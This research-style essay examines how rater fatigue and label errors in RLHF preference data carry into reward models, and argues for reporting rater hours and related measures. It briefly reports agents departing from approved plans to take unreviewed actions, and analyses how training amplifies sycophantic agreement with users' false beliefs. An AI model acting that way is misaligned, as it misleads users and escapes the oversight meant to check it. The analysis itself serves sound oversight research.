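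An agent may also depart from a plan that a person has approved. Mitchell and colleagues note that experienced developers sometimes assume an agent will follow its plan. If the agent meets an obstacle and improvises, it takes actions that nobody reviewed. Plan review therefore works better alongside limits on what the agent can do without asking again. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and shows all the changes together. Batch review suits edits a person can undo, but not payments or database deletions.

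### Do preference raters tire too?

People who compare chatbot answers also make long runs of similar judgments, but researchers know much less about how fatigue affects them. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that stress and changes in attention can shift which answers raters prefer. They propose a plan for testing this but present no data. They note that most public evidence of strain among annotators comes from content moderation and safety labeling, where people may read disturbing material for hours.

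Existing datasets can't easily fill the gap. They typically contain the prompts, answers and choices, often with timestamps. But Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that they usually lack records of time on task, breaks and workload, and don't reliably identify the rater. Without that information, outsiders can't tell whether one person made 200 comparisons in a row or 20 people made ten each.

The findings on rare targets probably apply less when raters compare two answers. If developers shuffle the order, the better answer appears in each position about half the time, so raters have no default choice that is nearly always right. Safety labeling is more like baggage screening when violations are rare. Tired raters could still read less of each answer and judge it by length or tone. Practice can offset fatigue by improving performance, as it did for the fact-checkers at Google DeepMind, so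 steady accuracy over a session could hide some fatigue.

A developer could look for fatigue by placing comparisons with known answers at random points in each session. The developer would need about 1,250 judgments of these comparisons from early in the sessions and another 1,250 from late to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 75% to 70%, at the usual 5% significance level. If each rater supplied ten early and ten late judgments, that would take 125 raters, or more if some comparisons are much harder than others.

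Approvals of an agent's actions can also become training data. Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers who count each approval as a success may be rewarding the agent for work that a tired person never read.

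## How do rater errors carry over into a reward model?

A preference dataset doesn't mark which labels are mistakes, so a reward model learns from wrong labels in the same way as from right ones. Developers can make up for random mistakes by collecting more labels, but this doesn't remove a bias that raters share.

### Random mistakes

Suppose that a share p of careful raters would prefer answer A to answer B, and that raters click the wrong answer by accident in a share e of comparisons. A label for A can arise in two ways: the rater prefers A and clicks correctly, or prefers B and slips. The share of labels that favor A is therefore

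q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use the same formula but let e vary from pair to pair.

If p is 80% and e is 20%, q is 68%. Random mistakes pull q towards 50%, but A stays ahead as long as e is below 50%. With unlimited labels, a reward model would still score A above B, but the gap between their scores would shrink from 1.39 to 0.75 under the Bradley–Terry formula.

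With limited labels, chance can reverse the order. The lead to be detected is q − 0.5, which equals (1 − 2e)(p − 0.5). The standard error of a share measured from n labels is √(q(1 − q)/n), or about 0.5/√n when preferences are weak. Mistakes therefore multiply the lead by 1 − 2e but barely change the standard error, so a developer needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to get the same precision as with perfect labels.

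| Error rate | Labels needed, relative to no errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 25 times |
| 45% | 100 times |

The multiplier is larger for strong preferences. If p is 95%, an error rate of 20% multiplies the number of labels needed by about ten, because nearly unanimous labels vary little by chance when there are no errors.

### When a slower interface pays

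In the DxHF experiment, a new display raised rater accuracy from 61.6% to 66.3%. Under the rule, the number of labels needed is proportional to 1/0.232², or 18.6, for the plain screen and 1/0.326², or 9.4, for the new one. The new display roughly halves the number of labels needed, so it saves rater time if each label takes less than about twice as long as on the plain screen.

The true accuracy gain could plausibly be anywhere from half a point to nine points. With a half-point gain, the display would be worth using only if it added less than about 9% to the time per label. A nine-point gain would justify it even if labels took three times as long. If a comparison normally takes one minute, the extra 18 seconds add 30%, and the true gain has to be at least 1.6 points to justify the added time.

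This calculation assumes that mistakes are random, independent and equally common on all pairs, and that most preferences are weak. It also assumes that the developer has enough new pairs to label and that rater time is the main cost. Random mistakes in the reference labels don't affect the result. If a share w of those labels is wrong, the errors multiply each interface's measured lead over guessing by the same factor, 1 − 2w, which cancels when one interface's lead is divided by the other's.

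### Wrong labels in the test set

Developers usually test a reward model on labels from the same kind of raters who supplied the training data. If a quarter of the test labels are wrong at random, the formula for raters scored against imperfect reference labels gives a reward model that is truly 90% accurate a score of

0.25 + (1 − 2 × 0.25) × 0.90 = 70%

If 25% of the test labels are wrong at random, even a perfect reward model would score only 75%. An improvement in true accuracy from 80% to 90%, which halves the model's errors, would raise the measured score only from 65% to 70%. An 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the 5% significance level would require about 1,400 test pairs per model, instead of the 200 needed with correct labels.

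This ceiling helps check claims about how noisy a dataset is. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran a program that flags suspicious labels on five public datasets. It flagged between 1% and 6% of the labels in three of them, 39% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, a collection of human preferences. If 39% of HH-RLHF's test labels were wrong at random, no reward model could score above 61%. But Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025), in *Two Minds Better Than One*, report 68% for an ordinary reward model on that dataset and 72% for their own method. So either fewer labels are wrong, or the reward models have learned some of the raters' mistakes. The 39% is probably too high, because the program seems to have judged answers one at a time, and a good answer that lost to a better one would look mislabeled. Zhang and colleagues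 cite an estimate of 20% to 30%.

### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Suppose 20% of the labels in each of two datasets are wrong. In the first, raters make mistakes at random. With enough labels, a reward model can learn to order every pair correctly, yet it will score only 80% on test labels from the same raters. In the second, raters always choose the longer answer, which is the worse one in a fifth of the pairs. A reward model that learns to favor length will score 100% on those raters' test labels although only 80% of its choices are right, so the test would rank it above the more accurate model.

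If raters favored longer answers, collecting more of their labels would only make the reward model's preference for length more certain. The same would be true if raters favored answers that sound confident.

An error rate above 50% suggests that the errors follow a pattern, since random slips would push it that high only by chance. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human choices contradicted the true reward 55% and 60% of the time in two tasks with a simulated robot hand. The raters may have judged well by a standard of their own that the reward didn't include.

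Raters and algorithms can differ in this way even when they have the same objective. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving game in which one route has collected more points so far, while the other reflects better decisions. A rater who rewards good decisions would choose the second, and an algorithm that assumes people add up points would draw the wrong conclusion about what the rater values.

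The researchers could bring people's choices closer to the assumed standard by training them or by showing them the relevant totals. Changing only the wording of the question helped in some settings, and it takes raters no extra effort. The training may have tired them, since people trained on one of the standards didn't apply it to a new task in a follow-up. Most chatbot comparisons concern a single answer, where these standards largely coincide, so the problem should matter more for agents.

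### How training amplifies a bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze what happens when raters favor answers that agree with a user's false belief. They assume unlimited comparisons, so random error plays no part. In the simplest case, all agreeing answers have one score and all correcting answers another. Training then multiplies the odds of an agreeing answer by

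exp(βΔ)

where Δ is the agreeing answers' lead in score, and β measures how strongly training pursues a high score instead of staying close to the original model.

Suppose the original model agrees with false beliefs 20% of the time, and raters choose the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. Δ is then about 0.41. The trained model would agree 27% of the time if β is 1, 65% if β is 5 and 94% if β is 10. When β is large, a mild preference among raters is enough to make the model agree almost every time, without any further errors.

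Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models have this bias. They added a user's mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions, generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with the models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several new answers on those prompts, agreement with the mistake became more common as the number of candidates grew. On the remaining prompts, which were the majority, it became less common. The test doesn't establish that raters caused the bias, because a reward model that lacks the relevant knowledge can also score a correction badly.

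They conjecture that a rater who writes the prompt and then judges the answers, as Meta's raters did, may believe a mistake in the prompt and reward an answer that repeats it. Giving the answers to a different rater might reduce this bias, but they did not test this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect similar amplification if fatigue or stress makes raters favor a particular kind of answer.

### Adding mistakes on purpose

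Several studies have deliberately flipped labels and measured how much worse the reward models became. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) did this with four datasets and reward models of up to 7 billion parameters. They concluded that performance is unaffected until 30% to 40% of the labels are flipped. With 30% flipped, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy.

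That description is too generous, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a reward model's best accuracy is 70%, keeping 90% of it means scoring 63%, which loses about a third of the advantage over guessing. The study also found that the predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5, as the formula for q implies. This improved calibration on one dataset, because the reward model had been overconfident.

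More recent results also suggest a moderate loss. A reward model in *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) scored 80.4% on the benchmark RewardBench with 25% of labels randomized, down from 84.3%. A "systematic shift" in the labels made little difference, with scores between 80.8% and 84.6%. But unlike a preference for longer answers, such a shift doesn't necessarily favor a particular kind of answer.

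Zhang and colleagues flipped labels in three datasets and trained reward models with 3 billion parameters.

| Training data and test | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, its own test set | 68.1% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| UltraFeedback, its own test set | 72.6% | 67.3% | 62.6% |
| Skywork-Reward, RewardBench | 83.9% | 69.4% | 60.6% |

The carefully curated Skywork data lost the most accuracy. On HH-RLHF, the first 20% of flips seem to have had almost no effect on measured accuracy, but errors in the test labels hide some of the harm. If a random quarter of those labels are wrong, true accuracy would fall from about 86% to 83% and then to 70%, a total of 16 points instead of the measured eight.

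### Effects on the trained model

A small loss in reward-model accuracy can still make the chat model trained with it much worse. Zhang and colleagues also trained two chat models with proximal policy optimization, one using a reward model trained on the original HH-RLHF labels and the other using a reward model trained on the same data with 30% of the labels flipped. The first chat model had a win rate of 74.3%, and the second had 48.7%. As training continued, a separate reward model, standing in for a human expert, gave the second chat model's answers lower and lower scores.

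A likely reason is that training searches for high-scoring answers, including any that a noisy reward model overrates by accident. An ordinary test set contains few of these overrated answers. In robot simulations, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) found that a reward learned from noisy labels looked closer to the true reward on behavior like that in its training data, but further from it on the behavior that emerged later. Adding more noisy data also appeared to make results worse, which the simple rule for how many labels are needed doesn't predict.

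Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train a small language model on summaries and dialogue, varying the error rate in steps from 5% to 50%. A ten-point increase in the error rate lowered the win rate by less than ten points when the error rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. The model still beat its untrained version at 45%, but not at 50%. This fits the steep rise in labels needed as e approaches 50%.

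Gao and colleagues conclude that the effect of noise depends on its rate, not its type. But they tested only random flips, mistakes concentrated on close pairs, and mistakes from random errors in the scores. None of these consistently favors one kind of answer, so the conclusion shouldn't extend to biases that raters share.

In the study by Xu, Ye and colleagues, the chance that a preference label was flipped depended on features of the pair, such as the length of the answers. They used DPO to train a model with 1 billion parameters. They measured accuracy as how often the model's implicit reward favored the better answer, and win rate as how often another AI preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model before DPO.

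| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback: accuracy | UltraFeedback: win rate | HH_Golden: accuracy | HH_Golden: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68% | 67% | 99% | 87% |
| 10% | 62% | 60% | 94% | 34% |
| 20% | 59% | 56% | 84% | 30% |
| 40% | 52% | 64% | 59% | 27% |

On UltraFeedback, accuracy fell almost to chance, while the win rate ended only three points lower. On HH_Golden, where the preferred and rejected answers differ much more, flipping the first 10% of labels lowered accuracy by five points and the win rate by 53. These results come from one small model, and the two measures moved together more closely for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback. Still, the small model's results show that reward accuracy can greatly overstate or understate the effect of flipped labels on the trained model.

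### When noise seems harmless

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), people mislabeled 5% to 10% of comparisons. These errors had little effect on performance in most games but clearly hurt it in Montezuma's Revenge.

Other reports of robustness may come from labels that were less wrong than researchers thought. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined experiments in which models seemed to learn mathematics well from entirely wrong answers. These experiments rewarded models for matching an answer key and didn't use preferences. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers were right. After they removed those, models trained on wrong answers were 8% to 10% less accurate than models trained on right ones. Real human mistakes were harmful too. Zhu and Kang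 corrected errors in 62% of 600 database questions, and models trained on the uncorrected versions did 5% to 12% worse.

Preference experiments have a similar problem, because the labels usually contain errors before any are deliberately flipped. If 25% are already wrong, randomly flipping 20% of all labels corrects some of those errors, so the error rate rises only to 35%.

### Better labels from real raters

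Flipping labels shows how much mistakes harm a reward model, but not whether a better working method would help raters avoid them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) comes closer to testing this. Adding human labels collected without guidance improved its reward model by 0.4 points. Labels from raters with guidance for each item improved it by 1.1 points, and the full procedure improved it by 3.2. In that procedure, raters had to check facts with a search engine and have an AI run any code, but they made the final judgment themselves. Looking things up takes time, so the gain per rater hour is smaller than it appears from these figures.

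Careful labels may also help more on some pairs than on others. *RLTHF* (2025) combined AI labels with human labels on a targeted 6% to 7% of the data, and the resulting model had a higher win rate than one trained entirely on human labels. An AI model judged the comparisons, though, and its preferences may have partly matched those in the AI labels.

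## Which measures should be reported with a reward-model gain?

Researchers who announce a better reward model usually report how many labels they used, but fewer report how many hours people spent producing them. Without the hours, a reader considering the same interface can't tell whether it would be a good use of raters' time.

### What papers disclose now

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public dataset from NVIDIA in unusual detail. It names the two companies that supplied the raters and reports that there were more than 6,400 of them, from 77 countries and regions. Each rater read a conversation and two responses, chose one of six preference levels or "neither response is valid", and justified the choice in 10 to 50 words. Raters could search the internet but could not use language models.

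The main text doesn't give the time per judgment or the pay, so readers have to estimate the hours. A conversation and its two responses average about 6,000 characters, or roughly 1,000 words, which take four minutes to read at 250 words a minute. With at least three raters for each of 40,476 comparisons, reading alone would have taken about 8,000 hours.

Some smaller projects report more about effort. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of AI models that judge answers about very long videos, reports hours, pay and agreement for its human raters. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for reward models that judge computer-using agents, reports a total of about 800 hours. That total includes the first verdicts, the review of disagreements and a second check of the hardest cases, so readers can't calculate the time per verdict from it. For *Reward Lightning* (2026), a paper on AI-generated video, raters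 scored 64,390 pairs of videos, and the researchers measured agreement on 1,000 of them.

Measured times matter because advance estimates can be badly wrong. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes a survey of 20 two-option questions that the researchers expected to take 10 minutes but that took 26.1 minutes on average. The $1.45 payment therefore came to $3.33 an hour, below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, instead of the planned $8.70. Breaks may have inflated the average, but reporting it lets readers see the discrepancy.

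| Source | Rater time | Pay per hour | Agreement | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | | | 0.89 (weighted kappa, after filtering) | Compare two responses and give a reason |
| *PlaylistEval* | 87 hours in total, medians of 7 to 11 minutes | $8.23 | 0.78 (alpha) | Choose between two answers about videos |
| *OSReward* | About 800 hours in total | | | Replay an agent's steps, give a verdict and a reason |
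| *Reward Lightning* | | | 0.68 (kappa) | Score two videos on three qualities |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | | | 68% same choice after three days | Compare two responses on a five-point scale |
| *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* | 26.1 minutes for 20 questions | $3.33 | | Choose between two options |
| He and colleagues | Mean of 56 to 57 seconds | | | Compare two chatbot answers |
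| CH-Wang and colleagues | 419 seconds, or 455 with error marks | | 0.47 (chance-corrected) | Compare two long answers |

The figure missing from a blank cell may still have been published, since papers often put such details in appendices or data files. The filled cells are hard to compare. Some times cover a whole project, while others cover a whole survey or a single judgment, and they follow different rules for pauses. The agreement figures also use different formulas.

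### A short list of measures

Researchers already have a standard questionnaire, HEDS, for describing experiments in which people judge the output of language software. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) introduced it, and *HEDS 3.0* (Belz and Thomson, 2024) is the current version. It asks for a copy of the interface, the wording of the question, the number of raters, their training and whether they were paid. It asks about time limits but not about the time people actually took.

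HEDS covers some of what a reader needs to judge a reward-model gain. The list below, which is not an established standard, combines items from HEDS with others that follow from the experiments on interfaces, AI assistance and label errors.

| Measure | Does HEDS 3.0 ask for it? |
|---|---|
| Active time per judgment, with median and spread | No |
| Total rater hours | No |
| Accuracy on reference items, by difficulty | Partly: it asks how researchers checked quality |
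| Agreement, before and after filtering | Partly: it asks for the method and score |
| Share of items skipped or removed | Partly: it asks whether researchers excluded any evaluations |
| Workload, where the study compares interfaces | No |
| AI assistance shown, and its over-reliance rate | Partly: it asks what information raters see |
| Gain per rater hour, at equal budget | No |

A median active time means little without the spread and the rule for handling idle time. Total hours should include training, screening and work the researchers later discarded. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, kept 821 of 972 judgments after removing incomplete pairs, failed attention checks and other abnormal responses. If the removed judgments took as long as the rest, each usable judgment took about 18% more time than a per-item timer would show.

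Accuracy needs a breakdown by difficulty because the mix of items can change the average. If raters see equal numbers of easy and hard pairs, and are right on 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones, their overall accuracy is 75%. If the interface lets them skip pairs, and they skip half the hard ones, overall accuracy rises to 80%, although they haven't judged any pair better. The share of skipped items would show that the mix had changed.

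Researchers can cause the same shift when they choose test items. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated some comparisons three days later. They chose the same side in 73.9% of comparisons (34 of 46) where they had first called one response much better, and in 58.6% (17 of 29) where they had called it slightly better. The evidence for this difference is thin because the samples are small. The researchers then tested reward models only on the "much better" pairs. That is reasonable if they want reliable labels, but the scores don't show how the models handle close calls.

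Filtering can raise agreement even more. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments per comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if those three still differed widely. If five people answered an A-or-B question by tossing coins, at least three would give the same answer, so keeping the three who agreed most would always produce perfect agreement. The effect is smaller in the NVIDIA dataset because the scale has six points and some comparisons had only three raters. But the published agreement figure of 0.89 was calculated after filtering, so it is weak evidence of how often raters agreed before filtering.

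Workload scores are useful mainly when a study compares interfaces, because a score on its own has no natural benchmark. They can show that one interface is more tiring than another even when people work equally quickly and accurately with both.

Researchers should describe any AI assistance that raters received, even when the AI gave no verdict. For *PlaylistEval*, a language model picked out the video moments relevant to each answer, and the screen underlined differences between the answers. Three raters judged each of 152 pairs, and 93% of their ratings favored the answer that the benchmark's designers considered better. The assistance probably saved the raters a lot of viewing. But if the model missed a decisive moment, all three raters could make the same mistake and still agree. To measure over-reliance, researchers also need a second group that judges some of the same items without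 help.

### Gain at equal budget

Gain per rater hour is the hardest item on the list to measure, and the number of labels is a poor substitute. Wang and colleagues report a gain of about ten points over the best previously published reward models. They also trained the same language model on different datasets, which allows a closer comparison on the RM-Bench benchmark.

| Training data | Comparisons | RM-Bench score |
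|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's earlier dataset | 9,125 | 77.3% |
| The whole new dataset | 40,476 | 78.5% |
| The multilingual part of the new dataset | 8,063 | 82.4% |

Using more than four times as many comparisons raised the score by 1.2 points, while using a set slightly smaller than the old set raised it by 5.1. The multilingual part used different prompts and raters from a different company. The best model on JudgeBench, another benchmark, used the English parts instead. These figures are not enough to calculate how much improvement an hour of rating produced.

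A fair test gives each interface the same number of rater hours, H, and trains the same model on the resulting labels. The gain is

G(H) = S(H) − S(0)

where S(H) is the reward model's score after training on those labels and S(0) is its score without them. Both interfaces need the same prompts, the same kind of raters and a separate test set with trustworthy labels. Dividing G by H gives the gain per hour, but this ratio usually falls as labels accumulate. A project with 100 hours can therefore look more efficient than one with 1,000, even if both use the same interface.

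In the following invented example, raters using interface A are asked to check each answer against a source before choosing, while raters using interface B are asked only to choose.

| Measure | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Active time per label | 3 minutes | 1 minute |
| Correct labels | 85% | 74% |
| Reward-model gain from 2,000 labels | 10 points | 6 points |
| Labels from 100 rater hours | 2,000 | 6,000 |
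| Reward-model gain from 100 rater hours | 10 points | 12 points |

Researchers who compared the interfaces only at 2,000 labels would recommend A, but B is better for a developer with 100 hours and plenty of prompts. This fits the earlier rule for random errors. Under that rule, one label from A is worth about 2.1 from B, but B produces three labels in the time A takes to produce one.

B's advantage depends on details that a table of active times leaves out. If loading documents and reading instructions added 50 seconds to every label on both screens, A would be better, because the extra time would be a much larger share of B's total than of A's. The list therefore includes total hours as well as active time. A would also be better if the developer had only 2,000 suitable pairs, or if B's extra mistakes followed a pattern, such as a preference for longer answers.

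The difference between the two gains is also small, so detecting it takes a large test set. If the scores are 70% and 72%, researchers would need about 8,000 test pairs per reward model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Testing both models on the same pairs would require fewer. Researchers should also repeat the training, since two runs on the same labels can differ by one or two percentage points.

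### The review needed to reach a required reliability

For oversight, it is often more useful to fix the required quality and measure how much human work is needed to reach it. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 16 AI agents and 750 clinical audits. In one type of audit, the agent decided from a patient's records whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and its confidence in that verdict. Routing would send verdicts below a confidence threshold to a person.

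The reliability of the whole arrangement is

R = ca + (1 − c)h

Here c is the share of verdicts accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right. The researchers chose each agent's threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. An agent qualified only if the lower confidence limit for R was at least 76%.

| Measure | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
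|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without any review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Cases sent to a person | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Accuracy on cases accepted without review | 84% | 78% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lowest h at which the agent still qualifies | 67.7% | 80.5% |

The third row follows from the formula and the published figures. The accuracies in the first row come from 375 cases, so the gap of 0.3 points is a single case. Yet GPT-5.4 needed a third more review to qualify because its stated confidence was a poorer guide to which verdicts were wrong, and a ranking by accuracy would not show this difference.

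The weak point is h, because Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would succeed 90% of the time and no clinician reviewed any cases for the study. To their credit, they published the last row of the table, which shows how much depends on that assumption. If reviewers succeeded only 75% of the time, Sonnet 5 would still qualify but GPT-5.4 would not. In the studies of web and coding agents, people often missed more errors than a 90% success rate would suggest, though none of those studies involved clinicians.

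The study also counts the cases sent for review rather than the minutes spent reviewing them. If Sonnet 5's cases took a third longer to review on average, its advantage in review time would disappear. That could happen because a better confidence signal should send people a higher share of difficult cases.

The amount of review needed at a single target can also mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 had the same accuracy, and Qwen's confidence was the better guide, but Qwen needed people to review 61.9% of items and MiniMax only 33.9%. Qwen's available thresholds were too far apart, so the selected one overshot the target. Chatrath and colleagues therefore prefer a curve that shows the review needed at every target. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026), a study of correcting labels in two logic datasets, uses a similar curve of accuracy against the share of items that people review.

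The same approach would work for reward models. Under the rule for random errors, interface B in the invented example would match A's ten-point gain after about 71 hours instead of 100. A developer can use that figure for budgeting more easily than a two-point difference.

### Objections to reporting

Shimorina and Belz (2022) call the overhead of completing a detailed HEDS form substantial, and the longer list proposed here would add to it. Belz and Thomson reply that the overhead falls with each use and that the gain in rigor outweighs it. Much of the proposed list would also take little extra work, because an interface can log times and skipped items automatically. Reference items take more effort: the *Reward Lightning* team made 5% of its pairs test items, and a similar share would use five of every 100 rater hours.

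The equal-budget comparison is the expensive measure, so requiring it for every dataset would be unreasonable. It makes sense when researchers claim a new interface is better, or when a developer is about to spend heavily on one. A pilot comparing two interfaces for 100 hours each would cost $10,000 at an assumed $50 an hour, or 2% of the $500,000 data contract that Lambert describes as small.

Detailed logs can also be used for surveillance. Kaufmann and colleagues, in their paper on real human feedback, suggest collecting response times, mouse movements and eye tracking to understand raters better, but an employer could use the same records to discipline them. The proposed list needs only start times, submission times and idle periods, and a paper can publish summaries instead of individual records. Small groups are harder to protect. *OSReward* had six annotators, who could probably recognize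 one another in a table of times per person. Outsiders need session records to study fatigue, so as a compromise, a paper could publish each judgment's position in a session without identifying the rater.

Measuring time can protect raters too. Without the 26.1-minute figure, readers of the negotiation study would have seen only the planned $8.70 an hour.

A more serious worry is that published times become targets. If a data company advertises 50-second comparisons, its competitors may promise 40, and supervisors may press raters to skim. Kaufmann and colleagues warn that crowd workers, who are mainly motivated by money, may settle for quick and easy answers, sometimes by repeatedly choosing the same option. Some safeguards can weaken the incentive to rush, though none removes it entirely. Publishing accuracy next to time makes haste easier to spot, but only if the reference items are hard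 enough for a skimming rater to fail. Buyers can also pay by the hour and set no minimum speed. A company could still improve its gain per hour by choosing easy prompts, so a fair comparison needs prompts that neither side selected.

Companies may refuse to report these measures to protect commercial secrets. Kaufmann and colleagues found that most of the academic studies they surveyed used fewer than 20 raters. They assume that ChatGPT's makers used many more, but note that the exact number isn't public. A company could keep its total hours secret and still publish relative results, for instance that interface B gave a 20% larger gain than A for the same hours. Outsiders couldn't check the total hours, but they would learn which interface did better. NVIDIA named the suppliers and described the raters for its dataset without obvious harm.

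Finally, figures from one task may not apply to another. Riley and colleagues declined to recommend a specific number of items for translation studies, partly because the balance between reliability and cost is "highly setting-dependent". They published results for a wide range of sample sizes so that readers could choose one. The supplier of raters may matter too. In the NVIDIA data, raters from Scale AI mostly gave firm preferences, while those from Translated, who judged the multilingual part, more often chose "slightly better". Different training or easier multilingual prompts may explain this.

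This is a good reason not to treat 56 seconds as the standard time for a comparison, but the figure is still worth reporting because two interfaces can be compared within one study even if the times don't hold elsewhere. Chatrath and colleagues sensibly tie each result to a particular agent, task and set of assumptions, and require a new test when the agent or the mix of cases changes. Developers could do the same for raters by running a short pilot whenever the prompts, the rater pool or the AI assistance changes substantially.
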